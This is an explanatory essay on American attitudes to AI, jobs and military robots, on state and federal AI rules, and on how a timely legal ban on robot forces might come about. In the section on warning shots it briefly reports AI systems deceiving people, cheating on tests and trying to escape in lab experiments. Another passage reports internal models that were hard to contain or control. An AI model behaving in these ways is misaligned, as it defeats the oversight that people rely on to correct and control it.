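Congress could settle the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon by writing its own limits on military AI. Its members depend on voters, and polls show that most Americans worry about AI in general and about jobs. It is much less clear that they fear losing leverage over the people who govern them. Their worry has so far produced few binding limits.

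### AI in general, and jobs

Poll results on AI depend on which answers people can choose. Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned, 9% were more excited, and 37% were equally both, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026). An October poll of 2,545 adults offered no middle answer, and 57% called AI bad for society while 42% called it good, according to *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (ABC News, 2026).

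*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys that chose their participants at random, and negative views of AI outnumber positive ones in all five. It leaves out panels that anyone can join, because they can be badly wrong. In one such panel, 20% of Americans under 30 called the Holocaust a myth, compared with 3% when Pew asked a random sample the same question.

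Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,397 adults in March, repeated several questions from a year earlier. Together with Pew's figures, it gives the best recent trends:

| View | Earlier | Latest | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 37% (2021), 52% (2023) | 52% (June 2026) | McClain and Park |
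| AI will mean fewer US jobs over the next 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) | McClain and Park |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI may make my own job obsolete (employed people who are concerned) | 21% (April 2025) | 30% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 69% (April 2025) | 74% (March 2026) | Quinnipiac University Poll |

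General concern about AI has risen unevenly. Pew's measure of concern jumped between 2022 and 2023, around the time ChatGPT became popular, and has barely moved since. Gallup found that attitudes improved for two years before worsening in 2026. The recent change is mostly among adults under 30, 55% of whom were more concerned than excited in 2026, up from 39% in 2024. Concern may also be getting more intense, since Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

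Worry about jobs is still growing, but most people expect the losses to fall on others. Seven in ten think AI will mean fewer job opportunities, while only three in ten workers are concerned about their own job. People who feel safe at work have less reason to strike or change their vote over AI. These survey questions do not distinguish people who fear only unemployment from those who also think unemployed people would lose political influence.

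### Concentrated power and robot weapons

In May 2026, 78% of 2,064 adults told CBS News (2026) and its polling partner YouGov that AI companies were encouraging the use of AI to give themselves more power. This is weaker evidence of worry about concentrated power than it looks, because people could say yes to every motive on the list, and at least 68% said yes to each of the others, including making tasks easier and advancing science. YouGov also uses the kind of panel that Roser leaves out.

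Other polls also show growing distrust of technology companies. In 2019, 58% of voters were more concerned about the government and 35% about tech companies. Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* reports a 28-point reversal since then, so voters more concerned about tech companies now lead by about five points. Seven in ten Americans say Big Tech has too much power, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026), although the Little Tech Association, a trade group at odds with Big Tech, commissioned that poll.

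In a September survey with the same title as the March one, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or AI agents doing harm on their own. More respondents chose humans (52%) than AI agents (33%). This fits fear of an AI-enabled coup better than fear of rule by machines, but respondents could equally have had terrorists or hackers in mind.

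Morning Consult surveyed 1,976 adults on 25 February 2026, two days before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic. *Bipartisan Public Demands Human Control of AI, Opposes Warrantless Surveillance* (2026) reports that 79% said a human should always make the final decision to use lethal force, and 54% were "very concerned" about weapons that choose targets and fire without human involvement. Only 21% would develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49% would research them without deploying them. But 56% had heard little or nothing about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

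These opinions may not be very firm. Morning Consult polled 2,200 adults in March for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). In the resulting *National Tracking Poll* (2026), 73% supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force before an AI-powered system uses it, and 12% opposed this. Yet 29% also agreed that AI weapons should be allowed to decide on their own to take a life. Since only 12% opposed the requirement, some of that 29% must have accepted autonomous killing without opposing a rule against it, or misunderstood one of the questions.

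Gallup found in 2025 that 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39% supported it, but Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) reports that opinion shifts once people hear that another country is building them. Opinion also depends on how the military would use AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including the United States. Fully autonomous lethal force was the least popular military use of AI in every country, but people were fairly willing to accept most other uses.

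All these questions are about war, so someone could want a human to approve every strike abroad without having considered whether anyone would be left to refuse an order to fire on a crowd at home. Even in war, official policy may be moving away from what the public wants. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that a Defense Department memo in January apparently dropped a requirement for human judgement over autonomous weapons.

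### Signatures, ballots and a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental work, until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. More than 100,000 people signed, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The range of signatories made it harder to dismiss the idea as partisan. But the signatures did AI companies no direct harm, so the statement could influence them only by persuading someone who had leverage over them.

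Local voters have leverage over AI companies because they can refuse to provide the land and electricity that data centres need. On 3 November 2026, voters sided against data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures in ten states, according to a CNBC count cited in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers* (Capital B, 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

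Most opponents of data centres seem to have had other dangers in mind. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65% of respondents opposed a data centre in their community. Of those, 72% gave electricity costs as part of the reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. Amodei thinks the hostility to data centres largely expresses broader economic fears about AI. If he is right, companies could reduce some of the hostility by paying for the electricity, as Anthropic has pledged to do, without addressing those fears.

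Whatever the voters' reasons, the votes could help people keep their leverage, because in Restrepo's model slower growth in computing power also slows the fall in the labour share. But a company that loses one local vote can build in the next county or abroad, so local measures would have to become very common before they limited total computing power.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason (2026) objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* that the ban would cover systems people already use. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for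 the next Congress. Newsweek (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* that Sanders was still urging the full ban in early December.

Even if it passed, the act would not directly limit robot forces. Ukraine's armed robots do not need anything close to superintelligence, and a ruler with many better robots could be dangerous without it.

Public opinion lies between the bill and current policy. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of 2,140 adults surveyed that month held that view, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. But 39% trusted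 neither party to handle AI well, and worried voters who see no difference between the parties have no obvious way to express their concern by voting.

### What the law requires, and when

Three states have passed laws regulating the companies that develop the most capable AI models. The New York and Illinois terms below come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, 2026).

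| State law | Signed | Takes effect | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | July 2026 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

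California's law took effect three months after it was signed. New York's will take about a year, and the first audits under Illinois's law will come at least a year and a half after the governor signed it. Enforcement may also be light. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million and fines them at most $1 million for a first violation, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

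The laws make companies disclose what they are doing and will let outsiders check it. They do not limit how much work AI takes over, who owns it or whether a government can buy robots to use against its people. Incident reports might reveal an AI system with a secret loyalty, but a ruler openly buying an obedient robot force would not count as an incident.

The federal government has moved faster, mostly without new laws. An executive order in June 2026 set up a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice, even though the order disclaims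 any licensing requirement.

A government can restrict an AI company within days if the president wants it to, but voters cannot easily judge whether it does this to protect them. As of early November, the administration would not release details of its AI testing framework (The Information, 2026, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Trump has called warnings about AI a "hoax", and in September he said AI executives had signed a "constitution" to police themselves.

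The public also sees only the models that companies release. On 24 November, Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff at both companies no longer thought their strongest internal models were safe to release. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and internal tests had found these stronger models hard to contain or control. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

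Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. Doing so could also give a few insiders a lead that would make a coup easier. Voters would then be judging the danger by public products that lagged increasingly far behind the internal models.

### Would a warning help?

A warning shot is a harmful but survivable event that alerts the public to a larger danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field of AI safety, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that people should not expect a clear one. He began with a 1968 experiment by psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, compared with 10% for those sitting with two actors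 who ignored it.

Yudkowsky argued that people who see smoke but hear no alarm do not want to look foolish by reacting first. When a fire alarm sounds, everyone knows at the same time that it is acceptable to leave. He thought no advance in AI would have this effect, because experts would keep disagreeing until very late. Even inventors can misjudge how close they are to success. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, but the two of them flew in 1903.

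Worrying about AI is no longer embarrassing. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. No single event set off this alarm, and Americans who want AI slowed down do not agree on how to do it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), doubt that an actual disaster would produce the right response. In an online supplement to the book, *Will there be warning shots?*, they point out that AI systems have already deceived people, cheated on tests and tried to escape in laboratory experiments. Each case was easy to explain away as contrived or rare. A slightly worse case the next year is no longer news, so people may get used to the danger about as fast as it grows.

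They also think an AI that could defeat humanity would not make a clumsy attempt first, so a disaster that people survived would probably involve a weaker system. People might then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, companies could argue that the world needed better AI quickly to defend itself. Gallup's finding on weapons suggests a similar danger with robot forces, since an attack by a foreign robot army might make Americans demand one of their own.

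Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from COVID and the attacks of 11 September 2001 that a shock mainly helps people who have a plan ready. They treat COVID as a wasted warning. Scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, but even a small chance that it did seemed reason enough to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, and no worldwide ban followed. The 2001 attacks, by contrast, helped US officials who already wanted to overthrow Iraq's government do so, although that government had little to do with the attacks.

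Some warnings have led to effective action. In June 1956 two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon, killing all 128 people on board, and in August 1958 Congress created what became the Federal Aviation Administration. The danger was easy to understand, and the remedy, central control of air traffic, was already well known. The dangers of AI are harder to understand, and the remedy is less well established. Yudkowsky and Soares add that aviation investigators can usually determine exactly why an aircraft crashed, while AI companies often cannot explain what went wrong inside a model.

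Amodei writes that policymakers have become unusually willing to act because of clear evidence of AI's risks, such as the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, together with early economic disruption and a public backlash. The June executive order, which he welcomed as an incremental step, gives this claim some support. Amodei sells the technology and has his own legislative proposals to promote, but those proposals would also restrict his company, so self-interest doesn't fully explain his argument.

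Job losses could mobilise far more people than a security flaw. They are an imperfect warning, because many white-collar jobs are lost through reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and pay may rise for years before it collapses. Their great advantage is that they may come early. Many office workers could lose their jobs to AI while the government still depends on human soldiers and police, who could refuse to act against those workers.

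A failed coup with robots would be the clearest warning. South Korea punished Yoon Suk Yeol and many of his officers within two years of his failed attempt to impose martial law, and Americans who had watched robots surround Congress would presumably demand limits on military robots. If the coup succeeded, they would learn of the danger too late to act on it.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy in Britain, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and daily life depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

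Amodei says Anthropic faced this dilemma in 2023 and 2024. It expected serious dangers but did not know what form they would take, and it feared that early laws would impose useless rules and miss the real risks. The company had already seen this problem with its own voluntary safety policy. He says a fixed list of requirements would probably lead the company to spend 95% of its compliance effort on things that mattered little. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws like California's, so that lawmakers could learn about the risks before writing stricter rules.

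By June 2026 he thought disclosure alone was no longer enough. He now wants independent testers to check the most powerful models for four dangers, including hacking and loss of control. He also wants the government to have the power to block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He worries that policymakers' early actions are at least a year behind the technology. Waiting to learn more before regulating is reasonable only if lawmakers can then act faster than the technology spreads.

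Collingridge advised keeping technologies easy to correct and avoiding dependence on any that might turn out badly. His advice is useful for AI and jobs, where nobody knows which occupations will shrink or how fast. A company could keep enough trained staff to run without AI for a while, as hospitals keep backup generators, though this would make it somewhat less efficient.

The dilemma is less serious for robot forces because the harm is already easy to describe and only its date is uncertain. People have long known what happens when soldiers fire on crowds, and they can understand why a ruler might want robots for this without seeing it happen. But limits will become harder to adopt over time, as Collingridge expected. Police departments with almost no autonomous weapons give up very little by promising never to use them on the public. After ten years of replacing officers with machines,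 they would have to rehire and retrain thousands of people to keep the same promise.

### Forecasts that were too slow

People who expect robot forces only in the distant future will see no urgency in limiting them. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored forecasts about AI over 18 months and found that nearly everyone had underestimated its progress. The public and superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) were furthest off. AI experts did better but still underestimated progress, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

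Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd was more bullish than most but still forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of the year. Models reached 94% by September. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 51% of Americans also said AI was developing faster than they had expected, and only 8% said slower.

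These mistakes are about software and sales over a short period, so they don't justify moving every robot forecast a few years earlier. Musk's delivery dates for Optimus have slipped, and self-driving cars took much longer than many people expected. But Todd's results show that neither the public nor the best general forecasters reliably anticipated fast progress in AI. A plan that depends on everyone agreeing that robot forces are close could therefore start too late.

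### The race in numbers

Suppose people want Congress to ban autonomous weapons and robot forces from acting against the public. Recognition means that enough voters and politicians treat this particular law as urgent, not just that they are concerned about AI in general.

- Legislation takes two years at best, about as long as Congress took after the Grand Canyon collision, or four years if the bill fails once.
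- Enforcement takes a year and a half at best, like the first Illinois audits, or three years if companies sue and the agency needs new staff.
- Robot forces become good enough to replace soldiers and police either 5 or 20 years after December 2026. These are round numbers inside the range over which Cotra and Lee disagree, since neither of them has forecast this event.

latest time to recognise the danger = time until robot forces suffice − time to legislate − time to enforce

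| | Robot forces suffice at the end of 2031 | Robot forces suffice at the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast politics (3.5 years) | Mid-2028 | Mid-2043 |
| Slow politics (7 years) | End of 2024, already past | End of 2039 |

If recognition comes at the end of 2028, two years from now, the law will be in place 5.5 years from now if politics is fast and 9 years from now if it is slow. Under the short estimate for the arrival of robot forces, that is half a year late with fast politics and four years late with slow politics. Under the long estimate, the law is at least eleven years early. In most cases, then, whether the law comes in time depends on when robot forces arrive. The speed of politics matters only if they arrive between 5.5 and 9 years from now.

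Only earlier recognition helps if the deadline is the end of 2031. Congress might reasonably wait for the first Illinois audits, in January 2028 at the earliest, before deciding what to do. If the politics then moved fast, the ban would take effect in mid-2031, half a year before the deadline. A single failed bill would delay it past the deadline.

The calculation is optimistic in assuming that people keep their full leverage until the deadline, since automation may weaken that leverage well before then. It also assumes that the law stays in force once it takes effect.

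Other routes could be quicker. The Commerce Department got Anthropic's models withdrawn within days, but a president would have to want the limit, and its main purpose would be to restrain presidents. City councils and state voters can restrict their own police without waiting for the federal government, though their rules would not bind the army. San Francisco reversed its policy on armed police robots within about a week.
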